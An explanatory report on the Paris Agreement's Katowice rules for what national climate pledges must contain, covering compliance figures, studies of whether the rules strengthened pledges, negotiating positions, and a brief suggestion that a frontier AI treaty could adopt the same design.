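# Minimum-content rules for self-set national pledges: the Paris climate rulebook, its relatives, and what an AI treaty could require

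## What is a minimum-content rule for a self-set pledge?

Some treaties let each state write its own commitment, called a self-set pledge, and submit it to the other members. A minimum-content rule is an international rule that specifies what the pledge, or a later report on it, must contain, but not what the state must promise. The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, has the fullest set of these rules. States adopted most of them in December 2018 at a conference in Katowice, Poland, whose decisions are known as the Katowice rulebook.

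A bare pledge to "cut emissions by 30 per cent" shows why states wanted such rules. It leaves open what the 30 per cent refers to, when the cut is due and which gases it covers. Take an imaginary country that emitted 1,000 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2005, of which 750 million were carbon dioxide, and 800 million tonnes in 2020. Its government expects 1,200 million tonnes in 2035 if it adopts no new policies, and expects the economy to grow by 60 per cent between 2020 and 2035. Even if everyone agrees that the pledge is for 2035, the same words fit all of these outcomes:

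| What "30 per cent" could mean | Emissions in 2035 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent below 2020 | 560 |
| 30 per cent below 2005 | 700 |
| 30 per cent below 2005, carbon dioxide only, other gases unchanged | 775 |
| 30 per cent below the 2035 forecast | 840 |
| 30 per cent less per unit of economic output than in 2020 | 896 |

The strictest reading of the pledge requires a 30 per cent cut in emissions from the 2020 level, while the loosest allows a 12 per cent rise. A target for a single year also sets no limit on emissions in earlier years, and the government might plan to buy carbon credits abroad instead of cutting emissions at home.

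By 2011, developed countries had put forward percentage targets under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, but other members could not tell what some of the percentages meant. A draft decision from that year, UNFCCC (2011), provided for workshops and submissions on a common template to clarify the targets. The unclear points included the base year, the gases and sectors covered, the treatment of forests and land use, carbon credits, and the factors for converting other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent.

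### What the Paris Agreement leaves to states

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound a group of developed countries to individual emission targets that the parties had negotiated. Under UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each Party (a state that has joined, or the European Union) instead writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and chooses its substance. Article 4.2 requires each Party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs that it "intends to achieve", and to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them. It does not require the Party to succeed, so a government that makes a serious effort and still misses its target has not broken Article 4.2.

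The duties around the pledge are firmer. A Party must submit an NDC every five years, supply the information needed to understand it, and account for it. It must also regularly report a national inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track its progress. International experts then review these reports. Bodansky and Rajamani (2018), in *General Issues in Elaborating the Paris Rulebook*, describe the result as a blend of bottom-up and top-down, in which countries determine their own commitments subject to internationally agreed rules and procedures.

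Lawyers now disagree about how freely a state can choose its pledge. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice found that Parties have only limited discretion over their NDCs, and that each NDC must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the treaty's temperature goal. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, finds much of this persuasive when the Agreement is read alongside the rest of international law. But she thinks it "a bit more of a stretch" to read requirements about content into Article 4.2's procedural duty to submit an NDC. She also notes that the treaty's compliance committee pursues Parties that fail to submit an NDC but does not review what NDCs contain.

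The ICJ's opinion is not binding, but Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) describes its legal significance as considerable. National courts may give it more effect than the treaty bodies do. Rajamani recounts that the Hague District Court cited it in a January 2026 judgment that found Dutch climate policy unlawful. Within the treaty system, each government still decides how much to pledge.

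### How a later decision can bind states

The Paris Agreement is short and leaves most of the detail to the CMA, the meeting of its Parties. The CMA is formally the conference of the parent convention, but only states that have joined the Paris Agreement take part in its decisions.

A meeting of this kind cannot normally make law. Bodansky and Rajamani explain that the CMA has no general authority to adopt binding decisions, but that the treaty grants it that authority on certain issues. One such grant is in Article 4.8, under which all Parties "shall provide the information necessary for clarity, transparency and understanding" and must do so "in accordance with" the relevant CMA decisions. By ratifying the treaty, a state accepts this duty and lets the CMA specify its content later. Articles 4.9 and 4.13 contain similar clauses on the timing of NDCs and on accounting.

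The CMA still has to use the power, and how binding the resulting rule is depends largely on its verb. In 2015 the conference that adopted the Paris Agreement agreed only that the information provided with a pledge "may include, as appropriate" such things as a base year, a time frame and the pledge's scope. UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018), the Katowice decision numbered 4/CMA.1, replaced "may" with "shall". From their second NDC onwards, Parties must provide the information listed in its first annex, "as applicable" to their pledge. For first NDCs, the decision only "strongly encourages" this. Negotiators call the information ICTU, short for "information for clarity, transparency and understanding".

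The International Court of Justice has since confirmed that decisions of treaty meetings can carry legal weight. Other international courts had also relied on such decisions in their climate opinions, but according to Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), only this Court explained why they carry that weight. A decision can create binding obligations where the treaty provides for it, and the Court gave Article 4.8 as an example. A decision can also count as a later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, which judges take into account when they interpret the text.

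That interpretive route is much less predictable. The Court used it to conclude that 1.5°C has become the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. Rajamani objects that the decisions it relied on reaffirm the whole original range, from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C, and that the Court never examined what exactly the Parties had agreed. For a new treaty, an "in accordance with" clause is safer because states can see what power they are handing over before they ratify.

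### How detailed, how binding and for whom

Content rules vary in more than legal force. In *The Paris Rulebook* (2019), Rajamani and Bodansky examine the Katowice decisions for prescriptiveness (how detailed a rule is), legal bindingness, and differentiation (how far a rule accommodates differences between Parties).

Minimum-content rules can vary widely in detail, bindingness and differentiation. Bodansky and Rajamani describe levels of detail that run from full substantive rules, through minimum rules that each state supplements, to a purely procedural duty for each state to draw up its own rules and report on them. Drafters adjust bindingness by choosing between "shall", "should" and "may", and by adding softeners such as "as appropriate" or "in so far as practicable". A rule can also differentiate by type of pledge, category of country or the support a country receives, or it can let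 each state judge what applies to it.

In principle, a treaty could combine these settings in any way. Before Katowice, though, Bodansky and Rajamani warned that some governments would accept a rule that was precise or binding, but not one that was both. They also expected that the more precise and binding a rule became, the more some Parties would want it to differentiate between countries.

The rule on required information fits that expectation fairly well. It is detailed and binding, but the words "as applicable" soften it. A Party with a numerical target must give the value of its chosen indicator in the base year, but a Party whose NDC consists of policies, with no such indicator, may give "other relevant information" instead. The rule therefore requires the most from governments that have already promised a number, and a government that wants to disclose little can make a pledge that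 is hard to measure.

A minimum-content rule lets a state choose its own pledge but sets what must accompany it. It sits somewhere between a free pledge, where the state decides both what to promise and how to describe it, and a binding target, where negotiators settle the promise itself. The boundary between the promise and what accompanies it is not perfectly sharp. A rule that every pledge must be quantified, or must cover the whole economy, would concern what negotiators call the features of the pledge, and it would start to shape the promise. At Katowice the Parties postponed further guidance on features.

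### Four instruments

Content rules come in four forms, and the Paris system uses all of them.

A list of required information specifies what a Party must report about its pledge but lets the Party decide what to pledge. The first annex to the UNFCCC decision of 2018 is such a list. Its seven headings run from the pledge's reference point to its contribution to the parent convention's objective. A Party must state its base year, for example, but can choose any year.

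A fixed method governs how a state works out its answer. Parties must account for their emissions using methodologies and common metrics that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has assessed and the CMA has adopted. Two countries with the same power stations, herds and forests should then report roughly the same total. The IPCC's guidelines may not cover some pledges, such as a promise to build a certain amount of solar capacity, and a Party with such a pledge must describe the method it uses instead.

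A fixed format specifies where each answer goes. At Glasgow in 2021, the Parties adopted common tables, a standard electronic format for reporting emissions, progress and support. A reader can compare two figures in the same cell of two tables in seconds, while a specialist may need a day to reconcile the same figures if they are deep in two narrative reports and in different units.

A bounded exception relaxes a particular rule, within stated limits, for a state that meets a stated condition. Article 13.2 of the Paris Agreement gives flexibility in reporting to developing countries "that need it in the light of their capacities". This is narrower than a phrase like "as appropriate", which any government can rely on for any reason, often without saying so, but it is still not very narrow. Bodansky and Rajamani noted that the agreement does not define which countries qualify, so the CMA could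 either set criteria or let each country decide for itself. The CMA let countries decide, and specified which rules they could relax.

The instruments depend on one another. Without a common method, countries can answer the same questions in ways that nobody can compare. A strict method with no exceptions is likely to drive away countries that lack the statistics it requires, or lead them to demand a weaker rule for everybody.

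### How content rules could narrow discretion

None of these instruments limits what a state may promise, so any effect on its conduct has to be indirect and could arise in four ways.

The simplest effect of a minimum-content rule is to remove ambiguity. The 2018 list calls for a reference year, an indicator and its starting value, a numerical target, a time frame, and the sectors and gases that the pledge covers. A government that supplies all this has chosen one row of the table above and can no longer claim another. It may well have chosen the row with 896 million tonnes, but other countries and the next government at home now know that.

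Content rules can also expose choices to criticism. Under the UNFCCC decision, a Party must explain why it leaves out any category of emissions. A country with a large cattle industry that omits methane from farming must give a written reason, which opposition parties, journalists and trading partners can then attack. *The Paris Rulebook* compares this to judges having to give reasons for their decisions, which lets others argue that the reasoning is faulty. But the losing side in a court case can often appeal, whereas nobody can appeal against an NDC, so criticism works only if the government minds it.

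The rules may also hold a state to the methods it chose for its own pledge. Parties must keep their definitions, data sources, metrics and coverage consistent between the pledge and the later accounting, and must report any change of method. Once a Party has included a source of emissions, it is supposed to keep including it. This gives a government less room to switch to a method that makes its results look better.

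The last way works inside the state. A ministry cannot report emissions in a base year unless someone has collected fuel statistics, livestock counts and forest surveys. Where those data did not exist, the reporting duty gives officials a reason to ask for staff and money to gather them, and officials may then use the data to make policy. This could be the largest effect for countries with weak statistics, but it is also the most expensive to bring about.

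There are good reasons to doubt all four. The treaty requires its transparency system to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of sovereignty, so a poor answer carries no formal penalty. Rajamani observes that national choice has produced "a breathtaking array of contributions" that together fall short of the temperature goal. The shortfall is not conclusive, because content rules leave the level of ambition to each state, and the 2018 list became compulsory only with second NDCs. Detailed rules are also harder to negotiate, and Bodansky and Rajamani noted that some governments might see them as undercutting the national character of the pledges.

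The same design could be used for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Common binding targets would be very hard to write because governments disagree about how to regulate these models and AI risk has no accepted unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A treaty could instead let each state write its own national frontier AI policy, a statement of how it governs the development and use of these models within its jurisdiction. The treaty would prescribe only what that policy has to cover.

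## What must a country say about its climate pledge, and has that changed the pledges?

The Katowice list of required information (Annex I to decision 4/CMA.1) has thirty items under seven headings. Most countries that submit a climate pledge (NDC) now provide this information in some form. There is much less evidence that providing it has led them to promise more.

### The seven headings

Suppose the imaginary country from the previous section chooses the loosest meaning of "30 per cent", a cut in emissions per unit of economic output from the 2020 level. In 2020 it emitted 800 million tonnes and produced 2 trillion dollars of output, or 400 tonnes per million dollars. The last column shows what its NDC might contain.

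| Heading | What a Party must provide | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference point | The base year or other starting point, the indicator and its value at that point, the target as a number, data sources, and the circumstances in which the Party may revise the values | Emissions per million dollars of output: 400 tonnes in 2020, 280 tonnes in 2035, a cut of 30 per cent. Sources: national emissions inventory and national accounts. The 2020 value may change if statisticians correct either source. |
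| 2. Time frame | Start and end dates, and whether the target is for one year or several | 1 January 2031 to 31 December 2035. Single-year target for 2035. |
| 3. Scope and coverage | A general description of the target, and the sectors, gases, categories and carbon pools (such as forests and soils) that it covers | All sectors, gases and pools in the national inventory. |
| 4. Planning process | Institutions, public participation, national circumstances, and how the global stocktake informed the NDC | The environment ministry led the work and held six public hearings. The stocktake's call to triple renewable energy capacity informed the solar programme. |
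| 5. Assumptions and methods | Accounting methods, IPCC methodologies and metrics, how the Party built any baseline, and whether it intends to cooperate with other countries, for example by trading emission reductions | IPCC inventory guidelines. Output grows by 60 per cent between 2020 and 2035. No purchases of carbon credits. |
| 6. Fairness and ambition | Why the Party considers its NDC fair and ambitious in the light of its national circumstances | Historical emissions are low. The target is 25 per cent below the 2035 forecast without new policies. |
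| 7. Contribution to the global objective | How the NDC helps to achieve the parent convention's objective and the Paris temperature goal | The target slows the growth of emissions and prepares for an early peak. |

This government has made an entry under every heading, and its emissions can still rise by 12 per cent between 2020 and 2035.

Headings 1 to 3 do most to define the promise. A reader of those entries learns that the 30 per cent refers to emissions per dollar, that the year is 2035 and that every sector and gas is covered. Under heading 1, the government also states in advance the circumstances in which it may change its base-year figure, which will make a change for any other reason harder to justify.

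Heading 4 covers how the government arrived at the pledge. Under item 4(c), a Party must explain how its NDC was informed by the outcome of the global stocktake, an assessment of collective progress that Parties carry out every five years. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call for countries to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems, among other things.

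Heading 5 is the longest and most technical. Three of its sub-items concern only forests: how the Party treats emissions from natural disturbances such as wildfires, the carbon stored in wood products, and the changing age of its trees. These choices can greatly change a country's total without any change in policy. After a bad fire season, a government that leaves out wildfires will report much lower emissions than one that counts them. Heading 5 also covers how a Party built its baseline, including the main assumptions, data sources and models. This matters most for pledges measured against a forecast. If the imaginary country had promised 30 per cent below its forecast of 1,200 million tonnes, its limit would be 840 million. If its economists had forecast 1,100 million instead, the same promise would have set a limit of 770 million.

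A Party complies with the last two headings by making an argument. Annex I does not define a fair or ambitious pledge.

### From "may include" to "shall provide"

The 2015 conference had already named the topics of Katowice's seven headings, in the same order, in a single sentence. That sentence introduced them with "may include", and the words "inter alia" (among other things) let a government offer something else instead, so it is hard to see how any Party could have breached it.

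The UNFCCC's 2018 decision kept the topics, expanded the sentence listing them into thirty items and changed the verb to "shall provide". Countries are now obliged to provide this information, with two limits.

A Party must provide the information only "as applicable" to its NDC. This is stricter than "as appropriate" because it depends on whether an item fits the kind of pledge the Party has made. A country whose pledge leaves out forests can skip the forestry items, and only countries that act jointly, such as European Union members, must describe the terms of their agreement. Some NDCs consist of adaptation measures or plans to diversify the economy, which reduce emissions as a side benefit. A Party with such an NDC must still provide the information, but only about those reductions.

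Each Party judges for itself which items apply. Annex I does not require it to mark an item as inapplicable or to give a reason, although a Party must explain why it leaves out a category of emissions. If a pledge has no entry on baselines, a reader therefore cannot tell whether the item was irrelevant, officials overlooked it or they preferred not to answer. A new treaty could close most of this gap by requiring states to write "not applicable" and add a sentence of explanation.

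The other limit is that the duty begins only with a Party's second NDC. When many governments updated their first NDCs in 2020 and 2021, the decision only encouraged them to provide the information. The pledges due in 2025 are often called third-generation NDCs, as in UNDP's *What third-generation NDCs mean for global climate action*, but some were formally second NDCs, including those of Australia, Brazil, Singapore and Türkiye. For countries like these, the 2025 round was the first in which the information was compulsory.

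### How many countries provide the information

The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) regularly publishes a synthesis of the pledges. According to its *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), 91 per cent of the 64 Parties that submitted a new NDC between January 2024 and September 2025, or about 58 Parties, provided the required information.

The figure is high, but it covers only 64 Parties, which produced about 30 per cent of global emissions in 2019. The secretariat warned against drawing broad conclusions about the world from them. Seven months after the February 2025 deadline, fewer than a third of the 195 Parties to the Paris Agreement at the time had submitted a new pledge with the required information.

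The percentage excludes countries that submit no pledge. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reports that 45 countries had still not submitted one when the treaty's compliance committee met in July 2026, and that 12 of them had ignored the committee's repeated attempts to find out why. Coverage has improved since. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reported in October that the UN's 2026 synthesis covers the NDCs of 154 countries, which account for 71 per cent of global emissions. A draft decision from the November climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), puts the number of Parties with new NDCs at 167.

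The secretariat's 91 per cent figure also measures only whether Parties provided information, not how useful it was. A government can provide information under heading 4 by describing its planning process in one vague sentence or in ten precise pages, and the figure treats both the same.

A second count, in *GST in NDCs* by Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues (2026) for the German Environment Agency, found the required information in a somewhat lower share of NDCs: 63 of 75, or 84 per cent. Parties had submitted these 75 NDCs by the end of January 2026. They cover about 81 per cent of global emissions, including those of the United States, which left the Paris Agreement that month. The researchers used NotebookLM, an AI tool, to extract passages and then checked its output against the original documents.

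The twelve Parties without it were Angola, Bolivia, Burkina Faso, China, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Cuba, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. They submitted 16 per cent of the NDCs in the sample but produce about 38 per cent of the sample's emissions, nearly all of it from China. Compliance therefore looks better when measured by number of countries than by share of emissions.

The two percentages measure slightly different things, though. Beuermann and colleagues seem to have looked for information that follows the template, meaning the headings and numbering of Annex I, which many Parties reproduce as a table. They describe the template as mandatory, but the 2018 decision requires only the information, in any layout. A Party on their list may therefore have given its base year and sectors elsewhere in the document. Layout still matters to anyone looking for these facts,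 because the NDCs in the sample average 124 pages.

### What happened to one item on the list

Item 4(c), on the global stocktake, is a good test of how substantive Parties' answers are, because researchers can compare what a Party wrote with what the stocktake called for. In the secretariat's 2025 synthesis, 88 per cent of Parties indicated that the stocktake had informed their NDC and 80 per cent gave information to support this, so about one in eleven of those that claimed an influence did not say what it was.

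In the sample that Beuermann and colleagues studied, 92 per cent of NDCs mention the stocktake, but only 71 per cent refer to at least one of the fourteen paragraphs on cutting emissions that the researchers checked. Sixty per cent refer to the call on renewable energy and energy efficiency, 27 per cent to the one on coal power, and 19 per cent to the one on fossil fuel subsidies. No NDC refers to all fourteen paragraphs. Switzerland and the United Kingdom refer to the most, with twelve each. Twenty-two Parties, including China, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, refer to none.

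Some of these gaps are reasonable. A country that burns no coal has little reason to mention phasing it down, and coal is a minor source of electricity for most countries in the sample. But almost half of the countries where coal is more than a minor source also did not mention the paragraph on coal. The researchers concluded that governments appear to have chosen the paragraphs that suited their political priorities. Item 4(c) allows this because it only requires a Party to explain how the stocktake as a whole informed its NDC.

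*NDCs 3.0*, an earlier analysis by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), a US think tank, found much the same pattern. It was published in August 2025, when far fewer countries had submitted pledges. Beuermann and colleagues report that 83 per cent of the NDCs C2ES examined referred to some domestic policy or number related to the stocktake's targets, but only about a third explicitly mentioned the goal of tripling renewable capacity. The German study's 60 per cent is higher partly because it counted any mention of renewable energy or energy efficiency in connection with the stocktake. C2ES also found that some governments built their NDCs around the stocktake while others barely referred to it.

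### Did the list cause the disclosure?

The claim that content rules work comes most directly from another study for the German Environment Agency. After examining 20 NDCs, de Villafranca Casas, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *NDC Design*, concluded that the Paris rules on what to include "show a positive effect", since most of the countries provided the information. They applied four tests to each NDC and rated it on each as fulfilled, partially fulfilled, not fulfilled or unclear:

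- Ambition: is the new target stronger than the old one, and would it cut emissions further than the country's current policies?
- Comprehensiveness: does the NDC cover the relevant sectors and gases, and optional topics such as adaptation?
- Implementation: is the target part of national policymaking, with a plan to carry it out?
- Transparency: is the information clear and in line with the Paris requirements?

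The countries generally did well on comprehensiveness and transparency, but we can't tell from the study whether the rules were the reason. Every Party received the Katowice list at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The researchers compared each new NDC with the country's previous one, but much else had changed in between, including the quality of national data and officials' experience of writing NDCs. The sample also wasn't random, because the team chose countries that had submitted by April 2021 and tried to include large emitters and a variety of regions and target types. Governments that submit early may well be better organised than the rest.

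Most of the 20 Parties were updating a first NDC, so the list was not binding on them and could have influenced them only as advice. It was binding for three of the documents, the second NDCs from Argentina, Nepal and Tonga. Argentina's passed the transparency test but lacked some details on forestry accounting, and Nepal's also lacked some details. Zambia, which was only encouraged to follow the list, provided comprehensive information. The three binding cases give no sign that the word "shall" made a difference, though they are far too few to settle the question.

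Colombia and Rwanda also give some reason to doubt that legal force drives disclosure. In 2021 de Villafranca Casas and colleagues praised both for making their updated NDCs more transparent. Yet both appear on the 2026 list of twelve Parties without the required information, after the rule had become compulsory for second NDCs. Layout may explain part of this, given how the later study seems to have counted.

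The secretariat's 2025 figures allow another rough check because they also cover subjects that are not on the list. The share of Parties that included information about children and young people, whom Annex I does not mention, rose from 61 per cent in their previous NDCs to 88 per cent in the new ones. The share that planned to use international cooperation such as carbon trading, or were open to it, rose by a similar amount, from 64 to 89 per cent. Annex I does require Parties to state whether they intend to use such cooperation, but the secretariat linked the rise to the end of negotiations on the trading rules in 2024. So NDCs were becoming fuller in general, and at least one increase in a listed subject has a good explanation unrelated to the list.

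Some items also had little room to improve by 2025. UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* reports that, in the 2024 synthesis, 94 per cent of Parties had already put forward quantified targets for cutting emissions.

The best evidence that the list affects NDCs is in the NDCs themselves. Japan, Jamaica, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway and Singapore organised their whole NDCs around the template, and they would hardly have arrived independently at the same seven headings in the same order. Governments also tend to put information where the list calls for it. Of the 45 NDCs that refer to the stocktake's call on renewable energy and efficiency, 26 do so only in their entry under item 4(c). Some of those governments would no doubt have made the connection in another chapter if the item had not existed, but it seems unlikely that all 26 would have.

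The evidence suggests that the list has shaped how governments present their pledges and has probably led them to disclose more, though nobody has measured how much more. Whether it has affected the pledges themselves is a separate question.

### Did the pledges become stronger?

Fewer than half of the 20 countries in the 2021 study had raised their ambition. Only Argentina and the United Kingdom fulfilled all four tests. The study's short verdicts on each country show why so many fell short:

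| Verdict on ambition in 2021 | Parties |
|---|---|
| Stronger target | Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia, European Union, Jamaica, Rwanda, United Kingdom, United States |
| Same target as before | Australia, South Korea, Zambia |
| Weaker target after a change in the baseline or base-year figures | Brazil, Mexico |
| Stronger on paper, but no further cuts than under current policies | Kenya, Russia, Viet Nam |
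| No clear verdict | Moldova, Nepal, Panama, Tonga |

A casual reader would be most likely to miss the cases in the third and fourth rows. Mexico's emissions in 2030 could be higher than under its earlier pledge, even though it kept the same percentages, because it raised the forecast to which they apply. Viet Nam could meet its new target without adopting any new policy, although it promised a larger percentage cut than before.

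Citing such cases, De Villafranca Casas and colleagues warned that governments can make their NDCs "look good" by meeting all the requirements on comprehensiveness and transparency, or by rewording the target, and that only closer analysis reveals that the pledge is no stronger or has no plan behind it. Zambia's updated NDC is close to a pure example. It covered more gases and gave comprehensive information, but its promised reductions did not change.

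An NDC with all seven headings filled in looks like serious work, and people who check that the entries are there may look no further. This risk is greatest when compliance with the content rules becomes a headline figure, because readers can easily mistake a high percentage for a judgment of the pledges themselves.

The same entries can also help a critic. The imaginary government promises in its NDC to emit 280 tonnes per million dollars of output in 2035, and it expects output to grow by 60 per cent, to 3.2 trillion dollars. Multiplying the two figures gives 896 million tonnes, which reveals the 12 per cent rise in emissions. A critic can do this only if the government has stated its growth forecast. The forecast falls under a general item on other assumptions, which applies where a Party estimates the resulting emissions, and a government that wanted to obscure the rise would probably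 start by leaving it out.

Someone also has to do the calculations needed to compare pledges. The 2021 study compared five public tools for tracking NDCs and found that only one, from the Climate Action Tracker, converted every target into a common measure so that users could compare old and new pledges directly. That tool offered detailed assessments for only 40 Parties. Even specialists could not always tell whether a country's ambition had increased. There was too little information to judge Panama's pledge, and Moldova's government had changed so many of its methods that its old and new targets were no longer comparable.

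More recent figures do not show a general strengthening either. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* finds that the new pledges, taken together, would not cut emissions significantly faster each year than the 2030 pledges that governments revised around the 2021 Glasgow conference. The 2026 UN synthesis, as reported by Hürriyet Daily News, expects global emissions to fall 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also meet their conditional targets. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of roughly 60 per cent from 2019 levels. A year earlier, the UN had estimated a fall of 10 per cent, but that figure included the United States and relied on modelling for the many pledges that had not yet arrived.

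The pledges have improved on one measure of substance. In the secretariat's 2025 sample, 89 per cent of Parties had targets covering the whole economy, up from 81 per cent in their previous NDCs, a gain of about five Parties. Annex I does little to explain this gain, because it requires a Party to state which sectors its pledge covers but lets it cover only a few. Parties also encouraged one another to adopt economy-wide targets at the 2023 conference in Dubai, which may have had more influence. But Beuermann and colleagues found that 65 of the 75 NDCs they studied reported an economy-wide target as in place or on the way, and only 31 connected it with the stocktake. The others may have followed the call without saying so, or already been heading that way.

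None of these results proves that the list had no effect on ambition. Pledges might have been weaker without it, and governments were also weighing elections, energy prices and a change of policy in Washington. The 2026 study leaves open whether the stocktake changed national ambition or only supplied new language for existing plans, and it calls for further research. The evidence on the list as a whole supports the modest conclusion that countries can comply in full without promising more than they did before, as several have done.

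### What Parties could change

Under the 2018 decision, Parties will begin reviewing the list in 2027 and aim to adopt any changes in 2028. The two German studies suggest quite different fixes.

Beuermann and colleagues want more specific questions. Each Party would respond to the stocktake's main calls on cutting emissions, and agreed indicators would show which calls are relevant to it. A country that generates much of its electricity from coal, for example, would have to report its policies on coal or explain why it has none. The main weakness of "as applicable" is that a country can ignore a call and imply that it is irrelevant, and this proposal would make that harder. It would also make NDCs longer, and governments that now write one vague paragraph about the stocktake might write ten vague ones. Some would also object that a duty to answer every call comes close to dictating what a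 pledge should contain.

The 2021 proposal concerns what happens after submission. De Villafranca Casas and colleagues argue that someone should check every NDC and convert its target into a common measure. Independent research groups already do this for some countries, and the proposal is that the official process should make more use of their work, for example in the global stocktake. These checks would deal more directly with pledges that only look good, because the calculations would reveal both Mexico's higher forecast and the imaginary government's 896 million tonnes. Parties would also have to accept an outside calculation of what they had promised, and many have so far preferred to leave that calculation to others.

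## Why did states agree on required information but not on required features?

The conference that adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 left later negotiators to write guidance on the features of national pledges (NDCs), the information that accompanies them, and how Parties account for them afterwards. At Katowice in 2018, Parties adopted binding rules on information and accounting but postponed the guidance on features. Eight years later, they still have not agreed on features.

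### Three tasks from Paris

A rule on information could require a government to state which gases its pledge covers. A rule on accounting could require it to measure those gases by an accepted method and keep to that method. A rule on features could require it to include every gas. The imaginary government that promised to cut emissions per unit of output could follow any rule on information or accounting without changing its pledge, but it would have to write a new pledge if a rule on features required an absolute cut in tonnes.

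No decision has defined "feature". C2ES's *Features and Normative Requirements for Nationally Determined Contributions*, a technical paper from June 2024, notes that people generally take the word to mean a characteristic of an NDC, and that the Paris Agreement does not use it. The treaty uses "shall" for information but more cautious verbs for the characteristics it describes. Each new NDC "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the Party's highest possible ambition. Developed countries "should" have absolute economy-wide targets, and developing countries "are encouraged" to move towards such targets over time.

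### What the groups wanted

Ajit's *Divergent views on information guidance on NDCs* describes in unusual detail who wanted what at talks in Bonn in May 2017. It appeared in the bulletin of Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that tends to sympathise with developing countries.

Some of the most demanding proposals came from small islands. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Caribbean Community, wanted to require all Parties to provide information on the topics listed by the 2015 conference, and said it would be useful for them to quantify their NDCs. The European Union accepted that guidance had to accommodate different kinds of pledge, but wanted information that could be added up for the global stocktake. The United States rejected any "bifurcated guidance", meaning separate rules for developed and developing countries.

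The Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), a negotiating group that includes China and India, wanted much lighter duties. China, speaking for the group, said that turning "may" into "shall" would look like trying to renegotiate the treaty. It rejected a common format, asked for flexibility and help building capacity, and wanted the guidance to apply only to pledges for the years after 2030. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, argued that the content of the information should be optional and that developed countries should supply more detail.

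India proposed starting with mandatory elements for developed countries only, including the finance they planned to provide. It also opposed converting every pledge into an absolute cut in emissions. It argued that pledges did not need a common format to be comparable, because the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on the emissions gap already compared them. But those reports depend on what governments disclose.

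Developing countries did not all agree. South Africa thought Parties could standardise some of the information to make it comparable. Brazil wanted clear guidance but no common format.

In November 2017 the two co-facilitators chairing the talks compiled the proposals on all three tasks. Their note, UNFCCC's *Preliminary material in preparation for the first iteration of the informal note* (2017), gives two options for new features. One is "no text", and the other is a list of suggestions from various Parties, including that pledges be quantifiable, cover all significant sectors and gases, and reflect a link to the country's long-term strategy.

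The same list includes quantified support for developing countries. Anyone who raised the question of required features therefore risked a debate over whether to require finance pledges too. A European government that wanted China to promise an absolute cut in emissions might have had to promise a sum of money in its own NDC.

### What Katowice settled

On information, each side got part of what it had asked for:

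| Point in dispute | Positions in 2017 | Katowice decision |
|---|---|---|
| Must a Party provide the information? | Caribbean Community: yes. LMDC and Arab Group: no, because the 2015 text says "may". | "Shall provide", as applicable to the pledge |
| Is there one list for everyone? | Developed countries: yes. LMDC, Arab Group and India: no. | One list |
| When does the duty begin? | Some Parties: with the NDCs due by 2020. Brazil and India: with second NDCs. China: with pledges for after 2030. | With second NDCs |
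| Is there a common format? | Some Parties: a table attached to the NDC. China, Brazil and the Arab Group: no. | Any layout |
| Must developed countries include planned finance? | India and the Arab Group: yes. United States: the duty concerns only emissions. | No such item |

China didn't get the verb it wanted, but it nearly got the timing it wanted. If a country's first pledge ran to 2030, its second would normally cover the years after that. The words "as applicable" also resemble Japan's idea that the guidance should specify what information suited each type of NDC.

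Negotiations over accounting followed a similar course. In some of the views that the UNFCCC compiled in 2017, accounting meant a common set of methods for tracking every pledge. In others, countries would have a duty to account for their NDCs but no common method, and one proposal would have let developing countries use their own methods. At Katowice, the Parties adopted the IPCC's methods for everyone, with an exception for pledges that those methods do not cover.

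The decision says only that the treaty's provisions already outline the features of NDCs and that Parties will continue considering further guidance on them in 2024. Governments that wanted no new features could point to the existing provisions, while those that wanted more had a date for further talks. That date was only about three months before the next round of NDCs was due, in February 2025.

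### Rows and columns at Glasgow

The Katowice rules set out what Parties must or should report on their emissions and progress, but not the format of the reporting tables. Parties had planned to agree on the tables in 2020, but the pandemic delayed the decision until the Glasgow conference in November 2021. That left three years to build the software before the first reports were due.

The hardest question was how the reporting tables should show flexibility, the right of developing countries with limited capacity to relax certain reporting rules. This was still unresolved a few weeks before the conference, according to the UNFCCC's *Information Note on Matters Relating to Methodological Issues under the Paris Agreement*. Some developing countries wanted to drop the rows and columns they did not have to fill in, while developed countries wanted everyone to use the same tables and mark the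 gaps.

The Parties kept all the rows and columns in the reporting tables and agreed on a notation key, a short code that a country enters where it uses flexibility. Suppose a country cannot yet measure one industrial gas and uses its flexibility to leave it out. If the row stays in the table with the code in the empty cell, a reader can see what is missing and check whether it appears in the next report. If the row disappears, the table looks complete, and its total seems comparable with totals that include the gas. Software that combines many countries' tables also works best when every figure has a fixed place. But a table full of marked gaps draws attention to a weak statistics office, and a government might fairly ask why it should have to publish one when the rules allow it to report less.

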